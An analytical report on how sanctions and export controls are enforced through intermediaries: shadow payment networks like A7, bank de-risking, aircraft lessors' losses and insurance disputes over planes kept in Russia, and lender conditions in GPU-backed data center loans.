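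### Paying without the big banks

A small bank with little dollar business has little to lose from American sanctions. According to *WSJ*, BlackSeaNews' summary of a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, a little-known Chinese bank had become a hub for billions of dollars in hidden payments involving Russia and Iran. About 200 smaller Russian banks were still connected to SWIFT in 2025, according to the Free Russia Foundation (2025). The United States can sanction a small bank, but its customers can move to another, much as tankers change flags.

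Traders can also use netting to avoid sending money across a border. Suppose a Russian importer owes a Chinese toolmaker $1 million, and a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company the same amount. An agent arranges for the importer to pay the oil company in rubles inside Russia, and for the refinery to pay the toolmaker in yuan inside China. The banks see two domestic payments. The agent has to find debts of matching size and persuade four companies to trust the arrangement, so netting costs more than a bank transfer. It also leaves few records, so its scale is hard to measure.

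Payment agents offer the same service to customers who have no matching debt. The largest known network is A7, which the Russian state backs. A Russian importer gives A7 rubles, and a company abroad, which A7 calls a sub-agent, pays the supplier from its own account as if it were the buyer. A7 has hundreds of sub-agents, and no Russian or sanctioned customer appears in the payment chain, according to MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says*. BNP's staff had to remove names from payment messages, but A7's customers are never named to the bank, so even an honest bank with good screening software finds no name to check against a sanctions list.

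*Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), a US Treasury statement, reports A7's claim to have handled 7.5 trillion rubles ($91.5 billion) by January 2026. That equals about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, traced just over $17 billion through A7's sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026. A7 has reason to exaggerate, but investigators may have missed many of its agents.

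Much of the money starts as cash. Rowley and Baghdasaryan (2026), in *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow*, cite leaked records showing that A7 took in at least 283 tons of ruble banknotes, worth more than $14 billion, between November 2024 and July 2025. Customers carried bags of cash to brokers at wholesale markets in Moscow. The system grew after Chinese banks became more cautious about Russian business. Pressure on the banks therefore moved some payments out of accounts that investigators can examine and into cash.

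Digital currencies remove another bank from the chain. A buyer can purchase tokens with rubles and send them directly to a recipient abroad, who sells them for local money. A bank may see only that sale. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned several A7 companies, including Old Vector, which issues a ruble-backed token for the network. The Treasury also links A7 to Nobitex, Iran's largest digital currency exchange, and to transactions connected with North Korean thefts from other exchanges.

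A7 kept operating after those sanctions. On October 1, 2026, the Treasury sanctioned the whole network as a criminal organization, proposed to ban transfers of funds involving its sub-agents, and issued an alert to help banks recognize them. Banks still have to find the payments, but they can now look for particular companies and patterns as well as Russian names.

### Customers who had broken no rule

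Over-compliance is easiest to see where banks withdrew from whole countries, a practice called de-risking. Correspondent banking earns thin margins, and the BNP penalty greatly raised the expected cost of a mistake. In a 2019 survey by Borchert and colleagues, 91 banks in 28 countries of eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, North Africa and the Middle East said why they thought correspondents had left. The most common answer, from 37%, was that there was too little business to justify the cost of extra customer checks. Another 32% cited stricter enforcement against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3% cited weaker demand from their own customers.

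The same researchers measured the damage to exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. In a sample of 23,751 firms, they matched each exporter in a town where a bank branch had lost a correspondent bank to a similar exporter, in the same country and industry, in a town where no branch had yet lost one. Firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35.2 points less likely four years later. Two years after the loss, their export revenue was 53.2% lower than that of the comparison firms. They sold somewhat more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports, and after four years they employed 11.8% fewer people.

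Those effects are very large for the loss of a link between two banks. One reason is that about 60% of branches in an affected town lost a correspondent, so a firm could not easily switch to another bank nearby. One of the study's two statistical methods found small differences between the groups before the correspondents left, which casts some doubt on the results. But a separate comparison, based on each firm's own main bank instead of its town, gave similar results for exports. *Broken Relationships*, a later version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, adds that some firms closed and that the damage is visible in countries' exports of particular products.

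The number of correspondent banks fell by 56% in Moldova and 14% in Latvia but hardly changed in Bulgaria or the Czech Republic, according to ZEW's *Withdrawal of Correspondent Banks Slows Down European Emerging Markets*. Export growth was 6% to 8% lower in the countries that lost the most correspondent banks than in those that lost few, and most of the exporters were ordinary firms. Some of the banks that were cut off probably did carry criminal money, so the withdrawals were probably not all over-compliance. The studies also do not separate the effects of sanctions from those of money-laundering rules.

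De-risking also weakened the enforcers' position. American and German banks' share of all correspondent banks fell from 73% in 2013 to 60% in 2019. Other banks filled part of the gap, but through longer and more expensive payment chains. As links in these chains move away from New York, the United States finds it harder to monitor payments.

Aid payments are vulnerable for the same reason as small exporters. Suppose a charity sends $20,000 to buy medicine in a country under sanctions, and its bank earns a $40 fee. If a compliance officer needs half a day to check the clinic, the supplier and the local bank, the bank loses money on the payment even if everything is in order, but loses nothing by refusing it. Governments usually exempt food, medicine and aid, but *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) points out that such exemptions often fail because the companies applying them over-comply.

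OFAC's usual remedy is a general license, which permits a whole category of transactions. After the earthquake in Syria in February 2023, for example, it licensed relief payments for 180 days. But banks must still pay to check that each payment qualifies, and they have little reason to set up new checks for six months of small transfers. Licenses work better for profitable trade. When the United States licensed dealings in Russian oil already at sea in March 2026, Western tankers took a larger share of the trade within two months, because one cargo is worth tens of millions of dollars.

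Official assurances have a poor record of persuading large banks. In May 2016 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers in London to tell them they could lawfully do business with Iran under the nuclear agreement. HSBC, which had paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle US money-laundering and sanctions cases, publicly replied that it did not intend to do any new business involving Iran. Other US sanctions on Iran remained in force, and Kerry could not promise how prosecutors or a later administration would treat the bank. The next administration left the agreement in 2018.

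## Aircraft lessors and the planes left in Russia

Unlike a bank, which can refuse a payment but does not own the goods being bought, an aircraft lessor owns the plane, and its contract lets it take the plane back if the airline breaks the terms. In February 2022 Western governments ordered lessors to end their leases with Russian airlines. Russia kept most of the planes, and lessors and insurers are still in court over who pays for them.

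### How an aircraft lease works

An aircraft lessor buys a plane and rents it to an airline for several years, keeping legal ownership. The airline pays a security deposit up front and often maintenance reserves, which are regular payments that the lessor later uses to reimburse the cost of major repairs. Some airlines provide a bank's letter of credit instead. If the airline defaults, the lessor can set this money against what the airline owes.

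The airline must also insure the plane against ordinary risks, such as crashes, and war risks, which include detention by a government. Russian airlines had to use a Russian insurer, so their leases generally required that insurer to pass most of the risk to reinsurers, mainly in London and other international markets. Lessors buy their own insurance in case the airline's policy does not pay.

An airline that stops paying rent or loses its insurance is in default, and the lessor can then end the lease and demand the plane back. Leases usually also let the lessor end them if they become illegal. The Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty, supports these rights across borders. It created an international registry of lessors' and lenders' claims on aircraft, and it lets an airline authorize the lessor in advance to take the plane off its national register and export it. Russia has been a party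 since 2011.

National registers are a further safeguard. A plane can be on only one country's register, and that country certifies it as fit to fly. The planes that AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, had in Russia were registered in Bermuda or Ireland, so in principle Russia could not take them over.

### Two weeks in 2022

*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the English High Court's trial judgment on the lessors' insurance claims, gives the fullest account of what happened.

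| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 25 | The EU bans the supply of aircraft to Russia and gives lessors until March 28 to end existing leases |
| March 1 | Britain imposes a similar ban with no transition period |
| March 5 | Russia's aviation agency "recommends" that airlines stop flying foreign-registered leased planes abroad |
| March 10 | A Russian ban on exporting aircraft takes effect |
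| March 12 | Bermuda suspends the airworthiness certificates of planes operating in Russia |
| March 14 | A Russian law allows the aviation agency to certify foreign-leased planes itself |

The lessors acted before the EU's deadline. The EU had also banned insurance for planes used in Russia, which put airlines in breach of their leases. On March 1 the lessor Genesis declared a default because its airline's reinsurance was no longer valid. By March 10 AerCap had terminated all its leases on the planes it later claimed for.

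The notices achieved little because the airlines could no longer decide whether to return the planes. Red Wings, which had already planned to switch to Russian jets, grounded its leased Airbus jets and asked to return them, but the government refused. Managers at another airline, I-Fly, met a lessor's representative at a hotel because they feared punishment for cooperating, and told him that staff might go to prison if they gave the plane back. Prosecutors had reportedly warned that assisting foreign organizations against Russia's security could be treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Butcher concluded that at least eight airlines saw advantages in returning some of their planes. The leases gave lessors rights against the airlines, but the Russian state was preventing the planes from leaving.

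Russia's new registration procedure required neither the lessor's consent nor proof that the plane had been removed from its old register. On March 22 Vitaly Savelyev, the transport minister, said Russia had already transferred almost 800 planes to its own register.

Estimates of how many planes were at stake depend on which planes are counted. According to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026), Russian airlines had 515 leased planes when the sanctions began. In a first round, foreign authorities seized some and airlines returned or bought others, which left 407, or about 79%. *Seized but Not Lost*, by the credit rating agency KBRA, values the aircraft that Russia retained at about $10 billion.

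### Seizing a plane abroad

Lessors had a better chance of recovering a plane once it left Russia. AerCap tracked its planes, or learned from a cooperative airline where one was going. When one left Russian airspace, AerCap terminated the lease if it had not already done so, and obtained a letter from the country of registration confirming that the plane's airworthiness certificate was suspended. It then sent the lease termination and the letter to the aviation authority at the destination and asked it to ground the plane.

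The method worked mainly when the airline helped. AerCap recovered 18 of the 28 planes it had leased to three groups of airlines with Turkish connections, and the airline cooperated in every case but one. Azur Air, for instance, agreed to fly a plane to Egypt and have someone pull some of its circuit plugs, so that the airline could report a technical fault while AerCap applied to seize the plane. Even then, Egypt, under Russian pressure, did not release the plane until after AerCap's representatives met the aviation minister in October.

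Foreign governments often let planes go when the airline resisted. The Dominican Republic and Egypt both allowed planes to depart despite AerCap's requests. On June 2, 2022, AerCap obtained a court order in Sri Lanka to hold an Aeroflot jet. Russia threatened to withdraw an arrangement to supply Sri Lanka with oil and gas, Aeroflot said it would stop flying there, and the country released the jet four days later.

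The risk of seizure still restricted where the planes could go. For two months after the export ban, the planes in the court case flew abroad only to Belarus and four Central Asian countries. A new owner can also face restrictions because of a plane's past. According to the German news report *EuGH lässt Klage gegen Flugverbot für ehemals russische Flugzeuge zu*, the EU imposed a flight ban on two formerly Russian aircraft that a Kyrgyz airline had bought, and the EU's top court has allowed the airline to challenge it.

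### How Russian airlines kept flying

Russia had little choice but to keep the foreign planes, because in April 2022 they carried about 95% of its airline passengers. The government spent 174 billion rubles supporting aviation that year. It tied 110 billion of that to the distance airlines carried passengers, because Savelyev feared that airlines given cash would park or sell their planes. Airlines carried 95 million passengers in 2022, 14% fewer than the year before. Savelyev blamed closed airports for this, so the figures do not show how much the sanctions contributed.

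The ban on parts and maintenance harmed some operators more than others. I-Fly could not maintain a leased Airbus in Moscow, and David Houlihan of the lessor DAE described it in court as "a paperweight sitting in Vnukovo airport". AirBridgeCargo, Russia's largest cargo airline, has not operated any of its aircraft since March 2022. That May it asked permission to return all 18 of its planes because sanctions left no prospect of keeping them airworthy.

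The big passenger airlines kept flying. In a June 2022 plan, the government expected at least 70% of the foreign fleet to be operational until the end of 2025, which suggests officials were prepared to lose as much as 30%. Meduza reported in November 2026 that the transport ministry wanted to extend the special rules for leased planes to the end of 2028. Withholding parts has made flying more difficult and expensive for Russia but has not forced it to return the planes.

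### Selling the planes to the people who had them

Lessors could still sell the planes to Russian airlines. In August 2022 the Russian transport ministry asked airlines which planes they would buy, offering 15-year loans at 1.5% from the country's sovereign wealth fund. From August 2023 several lessors reached settlements with the airlines and a Russian insurer, which KBRA identifies as NSK. AerCap received $1.3 billion from six deals, and DAE received $119 million for planes it had leased to Aeroflot. By 2025, Russian airlines had settled claims on 204 of the 407 remaining planes, according to Meduza.

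The settlements needed care because Western governments had banned aircraft sales to Russia. The US Commerce Department authorized DAE to settle. The European Commission advised that insurance was allowed where it benefited the non-Russian owner of a plane that Russia had kept against the owner's will. Some settlements transferred title to the airlines, which then no longer had to fear that the lessor would seize the plane abroad.

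Allowing the settlements fits poorly with sanctions meant to deprive Russia of aircraft, but blocking them would have left the lessors unpaid while the airlines went on flying the planes. Butcher found that the Russian side had a strong bargaining position and that the settlements were AerCap's only prompt way to recover any value from Russia.

### The fight over war-risk insurance

The lessors also claimed on their own backup insurance. The High Court's summary of its judgment, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), describes six cases over 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, with an insured value of more than $4.5 billion. Several parties settled, and claims worth more than $3 billion went to trial, according to Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute*.

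The insurers first argued that the lessors had no cover. They said the backup policies only replaced the insurance that the airline should have bought, and the airline had lost nothing because it still had the plane. Lessors could have bought a separate product, non-repossession insurance, for this situation. The insurers calculated that $100 million of the backup war cover cost AerCap about $1,868 a year, compared with about $900,000 for non-repossession insurance. At the lower price, an insurer would lose money if it had to pay in full more than about once in 50,000 years. Butcher still ruled that the backup policies covered the losses.

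The judge then had to decide when the lessors had lost the planes and why. Under these policies, being deprived of the planes temporarily did not count as a loss, so he asked when it became more likely than not that they would never come back. He chose March 10, 2022. By then Russia had failed to win a quick victory, Western sanctions looked set to last, and Russia had formally banned exports. He also found that the ban was the main cause of the loss, because even airlines that wanted to return planes had to obey it.

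This made the losses a war risk. AerCap's remaining loss after the Russian settlements was $2.05 billion, but its war-risk policy paid at most $1.2 billion in total. AerCap won just over $1 billion, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026). A law firm writing for Legal 500 called it the largest award ever made by the UK courts.

On March 1, before the loss occurred, some insurers began sending notices that ended or restricted cover for Russia. The notices usually gave seven days' warning, and a few took effect before March 10. Butcher held that these insurers generally still had to pay, because the aviation agency's message of March 5 had already trapped the planes and the export ban followed from it. One insurer did not have to pay its share of Genesis's claim, because Genesis had agreed in February to cut the notice period to 24 hours.

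The insurers also argued that paying would breach sanctions, relying partly on General Prohibition 10, the American rule against financing or servicing an item involved in an export violation. Butcher held that insuring a lessor against losing its plane neither finances nor services the plane. The rule was meant to control exports, and refusing to compensate Western owners would not advance that purpose. No American court had interpreted the rule, so his reading gives insurers little certainty in the United States.

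Other protections for lessors were more vulnerable. In 2024 the English Court of Appeal ruled that British sanctions, which have different wording, covered a bank's payments under letters of credit that supported aircraft leases. A lessor could therefore need a government license to collect on security it held outside Russia.

The insurers are still contesting the case. The Court of Appeal allowed them to challenge the main findings, including the test for when a plane counts as lost, and ordered a five-day hearing, but had not set a date by April (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims*, 2026). In May, Chubb and Fidelis, which had paid AerCap $57.6 million and $240 million respectively, lost a separate attempt to recover about $340 million (Corry, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*, 2026). In another trial, over the airlines'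 own insurance, the reinsurers planned to argue that Russian law stops lessors from claiming on it directly, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

AerCap has so far recovered about $3 billion since 2023, according to its results, published by Stockwatch (2026). Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss* (2026) reports that this is more than the company initially set aside for the loss. It is also roughly 90% of $3.35 billion, the sum of the Russian settlements and the remaining claim. Less than half of the recovered money came from Russian payments, so Western insurers probably bore much of the cost of Russia's decision to keep the planes.

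Sanctions also disrupted leases from Russian lessors. Liquidators of the Irish arm of a Russian aircraft owner are suing easyJet for $72 million, according to The Irish Times' *EasyJet sued for $72m by liquidators of Irish arm* (2026). They claim that in 2022 the airline abandoned six Airbus jets in Madrid and Cyprus, where the planes were not maintained and storage charges built up.

### Control before and after delivery

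On March 10, 2022, the day Russia's export ban took effect, Houlihan met AirBridgeCargo's owner in Moscow to discuss two planes. DAE had already delivered one and could not get it back, even though the airline wanted to return it. The other was still outside Russia, waiting to be sold to another of the owner's companies, which would lease it to the airline. The same customer had paid money in advance for both planes, but the ban did not apply to the second.

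Before delivery, a lessor can refuse a customer or a country, demand a larger deposit, or buy non-repossession insurance. Once the plane is in a country that will not enforce the lease, the lessor has to withhold parts, negotiate a sale, or wait for the plane to land in a country that will. GPU lessors have fewer opportunities to recover their equipment, because GPUs can earn money for years without leaving the building. A lessor that cannot disable them remotely may have no way to enforce the lease after delivery.

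## How AI data centers are paid for, and what lenders can demand

Aircraft lessors had little power left once their planes were in Russia. A data center's lender often has more, because it pays for the chips in stages and can set conditions for each payment. But it has that power only over companies that need its money, and the biggest buyers of AI chips have several other ways to pay.

### Where the money comes from

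Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had capital spending of $381 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected about $700 billion in 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a law firm's survey of the deals and the lawsuits they may cause. Profits no longer comfortably cover this spending. Analysts expected Amazon to spend up to $28 billion more than it took in during 2026, and Alphabet's and Meta's spare cash to fall by about 90%. The large cloud companies therefore sell bonds, and they issued about $121 billion in 2025, more than four times the five-year average. In late November 2026 the largest were on track to issue over $300 billion for the year, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

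A company can also keep the debt off its own books by having a separate project company borrow the money, build the data center and lease it to the company, whose rent repays the loan. Meta financed its Hyperion data center in Louisiana this way in October 2025. The project was funded with about $27 billion in loans and $3 billion in equity, and the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of it while Meta kept 20%. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* explains that Meta's lease runs for only four years at a time, so Meta also promised to compensate investors if the data center's value falls below a set level. That promise could cost Meta up to $28 billion. Oracle, which supplies data centers to OpenAI, has similar arrangements, including a $38 billion debt package for sites in Texas and Wisconsin.

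Much of this money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Quinn Emanuel estimates that private credit funds have more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. Morgan Stanley projects that these funds will provide another $800 billion for data centers.

Neoclouds lack Meta's profits and credit rating, so they borrow against their chips and their customers' contracts to rent them. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, closed three such loans between March and August 2026. The first was for $8.5 billion. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on it, it was the first GPU-backed loan with an investment-grade rating, which indicates a low risk of default. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the lenders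 are relying on Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion.

| CoreWeave loan | Amount | Customer contracts behind it | Interest above SOFR, a benchmark US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points on the floating-rate part |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two contracts; the public filing omits the names | 4.5 points |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Contracts averaging about three years, on a five-year loan | 5.5 points |

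The price probably depends mostly on who the customers are and how long they have committed to pay. In the March loan, CoreWeave itself guarantees repayment only if it commits certain ["bad acts"](CoreWeave).

 In the May loan, where the customers were presumably weaker, it guarantees everything.

Chip companies now support some borrowers. Clifford Chance describes manufacturers that guarantee part of the rent on GPUs, so that the lender still gets paid if a customer defaults. Nvidia has invested in Lambda, a neocloud that buys Nvidia's chips and rents some of their computing power back to Nvidia. Google, which designs its own AI chips, has promised more than $5 billion to cover rent that the neocloud Fluidstack owes to data center owners. One of those owners, the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf, used that promise to raise $3.2 billion in bonds.

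### Inside a GPU-backed loan

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for the May loan shows what lenders already demand. The borrower is a new Delaware company that exists to serve two customer contracts. It must keep its money and records apart from its parent's and have an independent manager whom the lenders approve. This separation is meant to protect the chips and contracts from the parent's other creditors if the parent goes bankrupt. It also means the lenders know which chips, sites and customers their loan depends on.

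The borrower draws the money in stages. Each draw can cover at most 71.42% of the cost of the equipment and its installation, plus fees, so CoreWeave must contribute at least $0.40 for every $1 borrowed for equipment. To draw, the borrower must submit purchase orders and show that it owns the servers, that they have arrived at or near the data center, that the power is on and that the required insurance is in force.

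Rent from the customers goes into an account over which the lenders have security. The money in it pays, in order:

1. running costs
2. agents' fees and expenses
3. interest
4. scheduled repayments
5. a reserve covering three months' interest and one month's repayment
6. other expenses
7. CoreWeave, if the loan is in good standing

If either party to a customer contract breaches it seriously enough that the other may end it, cash left after the reserve goes into a locked account. Lenders call this a cash trap.

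The loan-to-value limit of 71.42% applies when the borrower draws the money. After that, the lenders' main test is a monthly check that income after running costs is at least 1.35 times the loan payments due. In other GPU loans, lenders also test the collateral's value as it ages, and Quinn Emanuel expects lawsuits over those valuations.

Lenders receive monthly reports on installation and quarterly reports on operations. Within 60 days of each draw on the loan, they also receive the serial numbers of the server racks, but they get serial numbers for individual GPUs only if the borrower receives such a list. The bank that administers the loan can inspect the site as the lenders' agent, and the borrower pays for one visit a year.

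The borrower may not sell computing power outside its two customer contracts. Under one of those contracts, it needs the lenders' consent to propose a replacement customer if the change could seriously harm the loan. Consent is automatic if the lenders don't object within five business days, or if CoreWeave judges in good faith that the new customer is at least as creditworthy. The lenders are mainly checking whether the customer can pay.

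### Where a lender could add a compute rule

The loan contract already includes most of the steps needed to enforce a rule on chips, but a lender would have to add a question to each step.

| Step | What CoreWeave's lenders require | What a lender could add |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Identity papers for the borrower and its parent; copies of customer contracts | A list of customers, their owners and the countries they work from |
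| Each draw | Purchase orders, ownership, delivery, power, insurance | An export license that matches the chips and the site |
| Repayment period | Regular reports, rack serial numbers, site visits | An independent audit of where the chips are and who can log in |
| Change of customer | Consent, based mainly on ability to pay | A check on identity, and a ban on certain users or uses in the new contract |
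| Breach | The right to stop lending, demand repayment or seize collateral | A named default for losing a license or serving a banned user |

CoreWeave's lenders generally pay after the servers have been delivered. If a loan for chips going abroad worked the same way, a lender that checked for the export license when the borrower drew on the loan would be doing so after the export had happened. To check in time, it would have to require the license before anyone paid the supplier.

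CoreWeave's agreement is stricter about sanctions than about export controls. A breach of its sanctions clauses is a default with no grace period. Export controls have no separate covenant and fall under a general duty to obey the law. A breach of that duty is a default only if it would seriously affect the business and the borrower doesn't fix it within 30 days. A lender could treat the two alike by naming export controls in the sanctions clauses. The omission matters less for a borrower with American and Canadian companies than it would for a data center in Malaysia.

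These lenders still have a commercial reason to care about export enforcement. If the government forced the borrower to suspend service to one of its two customers, the loan would be in default unless the borrower found a comparable customer within 90 days.

Adding such terms is realistic because banks get involved while the contracts are still being negotiated. Clifford Chance says banks are helping shape GPU customer contracts during drafting so that the contracts can support loans, and that checks before lending increasingly cover export controls. It warns that terms are much harder to change after signing.

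### What a six-month license delay costs

Suppose a new company is building a data center in a country where the chips need a US export license. The building costs $400 million, and the chips and their installation cost $1 billion. A bank agrees to lend five-sevenths of each cost, roughly the share in CoreWeave's loan. That comes to $286 million for the building and $714 million for the chips, and the company puts in the other $400 million.

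The bank charges 8% annual interest on money the company has drawn and a 0.5% annual fee on the undrawn balance. That fee is the same as in CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the May loan. A customer has agreed to pay $36 million a month for five years, and running costs will be $8 million a month, which leaves $28 million. Repaying $1 billion with interest over five years takes $20.3 million a month, so income after running costs is 1.38 times the loan payments, just above the required 1.35.

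The bank will release the money for the chips only after it sees a license that matches the order and the site. The building is finished on time, but the license arrives six months late.

| Cost during the delay | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the building loan | $286 million × 8% × half a year | $11.4 million |
| Fee on the undrawn chip loan | $714 million × 0.5% × half a year | $1.8 million |
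| Staff and reserved power for an empty building | $2 million × 6 months | $12.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$25.2 million** |

The company also goes without $168 million of income after running costs. If the customer's five-year term begins when the chips arrive, the company receives most of that income later. If the contract ends on a fixed date, the company loses the income, which equals 42% of the money it put in.

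A six-month delay may put the company in breach of its loan even if the customer is willing to wait. If the final repayment date does not move, the company has four and a half years to repay instead of five, and its payments rise to $22.1 million a month. Its income is then only 1.27 times its payments, which breaches the loan terms even if it has made every payment. The company could also lose the loan for its chips altogether. CoreWeave had about four and a half months after signing to draw its May loan, so a six-month delay would have run past the deadline.

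The bank loses much less. It gives up about $29 million of interest on the money for the chips, but it can lend that money to someone else in the meantime. So waiting is the easy choice when the bank is unsure whether a license is valid, as borrowers in Asia found in late November 2026. The bank's main worry is the $286 million it has already lent against a building that earns nothing.

Buying the chips first would be worse for the company, because they would lose value while sitting in a warehouse. Under the assumption in CoreWeave's agreement that chips lose value evenly over six years, $1 billion of chips would lose about $14 million a month.

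### Which borrowers have to listen

Lenders have little influence over the large cloud companies. Days after closing the Hyperion deal, Meta sold another $30 billion of bonds. An investor who buys a small part of such an issue cannot demand a customer list, because Meta can sell the bonds to somebody else. These companies depend more on the bond market as a whole, though not on any one lender, now that they have less spare cash.

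The tenant of a data center may not need the project's lenders, even though the project company does. According to Clifford Chance, Hyperion's lenders did not receive the usual collateral for a data center project. They depend on Meta's lease and guarantee for repayment, so they are unlikely to threaten Meta over how it uses its chips.

Neoclouds are much more exposed to lenders' demands because they have to keep raising money. CoreWeave said in August that it had raised more than $30 billion in debt and equity so far in 2026. Lenders can add terms to each new loan. But 13 banks had named roles in arranging the May loan, and private credit funds compete with banks, so a neocloud that dislikes one lender's conditions can look for another. A rule that binds only some lenders would mostly make borrowing from the others more expensive.

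A neocloud can also escape a loan's restrictions after signing if another lender will refinance the loan without them. CoreWeave may repay the May loan early for a fee of 2% in the second year and 1% in the third, with no fee after that. On the full $3.1 billion, the second-year fee would be at most $62 million, a modest price for escaping a restriction that keeps out a large customer.

New developers have the least choice, but their guarantor may have more power over them than their lenders do. After Google guaranteed the rent, investors placed about $10 billion of orders for TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of bonds, so TeraWulf had no shortage of lenders. In return, Google received the right to buy up to 14% of the company. A government could ask the guarantor to impose conditions in such a deal.

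Nvidia could be a strong gatekeeper because it can withhold both its chips and its guarantees, and it knows exactly what it sold. But it has a conflict of interest, like an auditor paid by the company it audits, because its guarantees exist partly to help customers buy more of its chips.

Governments sometimes provide the money themselves. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would get about a third of their funding from EU agencies, which can attach conditions to it directly.

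### What happens when lenders sell the loan

A bank that keeps a loan for five years has reason to watch the borrower, but it has less reason if it sells the loan, because it keeps its fees and passes on the risk. CoreWeave's May loan was the first of its kind to be sold widely to investors and open to trading afterwards, according to Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised the company (*Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility*, 2026).

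Trading probably weakens monitoring. An investor with 0.5% of a loan would pay the full cost of investigating a suspicious customer but get only 0.5% of the benefit. Individual lenders in the May loan can inspect the site only during a default, so until then they depend on the agent. For most breaches, lenders holding more than half of the loan must agree to call it in. The borrower can keep competitors from buying the debt, but eligible buyers do not have to be in a country that enforces export controls.

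A tradable loan still has one agent, which receives the reports and can pass them to all the lenders. Investors also prefer loans with familiar terms, so an export-control clause that became standard in a few large deals could spread quickly. Selling loans on weakens monitoring more than it weakens conditions the borrower must meet before drawing the money, because a license check at that point works the same way whoever owns the debt later.

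### Why lenders hesitate to call a default

Demanding repayment is a lender's most powerful threat, but carrying it out can be expensive. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* points out that a well-located building with access to scarce power can remain valuable for decades, while chips can lose value much faster as better ones appear. In January 2026, CoreWeave began repaying a $7.5 billion GPU-backed loan from 2024 while the market value of the chips was falling sharply.

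In the example above, the company still owes about $462 million of the chip loan after two years of payments. If the chips lose value evenly over six years, they are worth $667 million by then, and a lender that seized and sold them would get its money back. If they lose 40% of their value each year, they are worth $360 million, and the lender would lose about $100 million plus the cost of removing and selling them. Export rules would also limit who could buy the chips, which would lower the price.

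The customer contract is often worth more to the lender than the chips, and a default could end that contract. So a lender that discovers a banned user has good reason to let the loan continue in return for a promise to remove that user, and perhaps a fee. It has even more reason if the chips would be hard to rent to anyone else. Such leniency is more likely with the August loan, because its customer contracts will expire about two years before the debt matures. CoreWeave presented that gap as a sign of lenders' confidence in Nvidia's chips, but in a weak market those lenders would want any customer who could pay.

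Lenders have penalties that are milder and easier to use than selling the chips. They could treat a suspected export violation as a reason to trap cash. The chips would keep running and the lender would keep being paid, but the parent company would receive nothing until an auditor had cleared the customer. In CoreWeave's loan, trapping cash also stops further borrowing under the loan. A neocloud that is still expanding would feel these penalties quickly.

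## Export rules that reach lenders, and the loan delays of late 2026

A lender has little reason to investigate a borrower who pays on time, even if the loan contract allows it. US export law gives lenders a reason through General Prohibition 10, which bans financing export violations. The ban mattered little for most data centers in Asia while Chinese companies could legally rent the data centers' chips over a network. A US rule restricted such rentals from November 19, 2026, and within a week banks had slowed or paused several loans.

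### The ban on financing a violation

Under General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations, nobody may sell, finance, store, use, transport or "otherwise service" an item covered by the regulations if they know that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. BIS enforces the regulations, which cover Nvidia's advanced chips. The ban applies wherever the item is, so it can apply to a Singaporean bank that lends to a Malaysian company without using US dollars. As with secondary sanctions, the threat is serious only for a bank that has something to lose in the United States.

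The regulations define knowledge broadly to include "awareness of a high probability" that something is true. Officials may infer that awareness if a bank disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided finding out. Never asking who will use the chips therefore doesn't protect a bank. If it asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies, it has a good defense, and a better one than under the December 2023 order on Russia's military suppliers.

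Suppose a bank pays a supplier $100 million for chips, knowing that the borrower needs an export license and doesn't have one. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, so it could reach $200 million. If the bank earns 2.5 percentage points over its own cost of funds and the borrower repays evenly over five years, the bank makes about $6 million on the loan. Regulators usually settle for much less than the maximum, and they would first have to prove what the bank knew, but even a 3% chance of the maximum penalty is an expected loss of $6 million, about as much as the bank makes on the loan.

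The prohibition also weakens the lender's collateral, because it covers both storing and selling illegally exported chips. A lender that seized such chips might need permission from BIS before it could recover its money. The ban can continue to apply after the illegal export. In March 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of the new controls, and warned that refueling or repairing them anywhere could breach General Prohibition 10.

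A bank's duties are less clear if it made a lawful loan and the borrower later broke the rules. Paying out more money would be hard to defend. Holding the loan and collecting interest may not count as financing, but no American court had interpreted the prohibition when Butcher considered it in the aircraft insurance case.

### What BIS told banks to check

In October 2024 BIS published guidance for financial institutions on complying with the export regulations. It recommended different checks at different times.

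| When | What BIS recommends | What a problem should lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Taking on a customer, and in regular reviews | Compare the customer with BIS's lists of restricted companies, and with lists of firms that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia | Closer checks, such as asking how the customer complies with export rules |
| After a payment | Look for warning signs | An investigation before the bank handles more business for the same parties |
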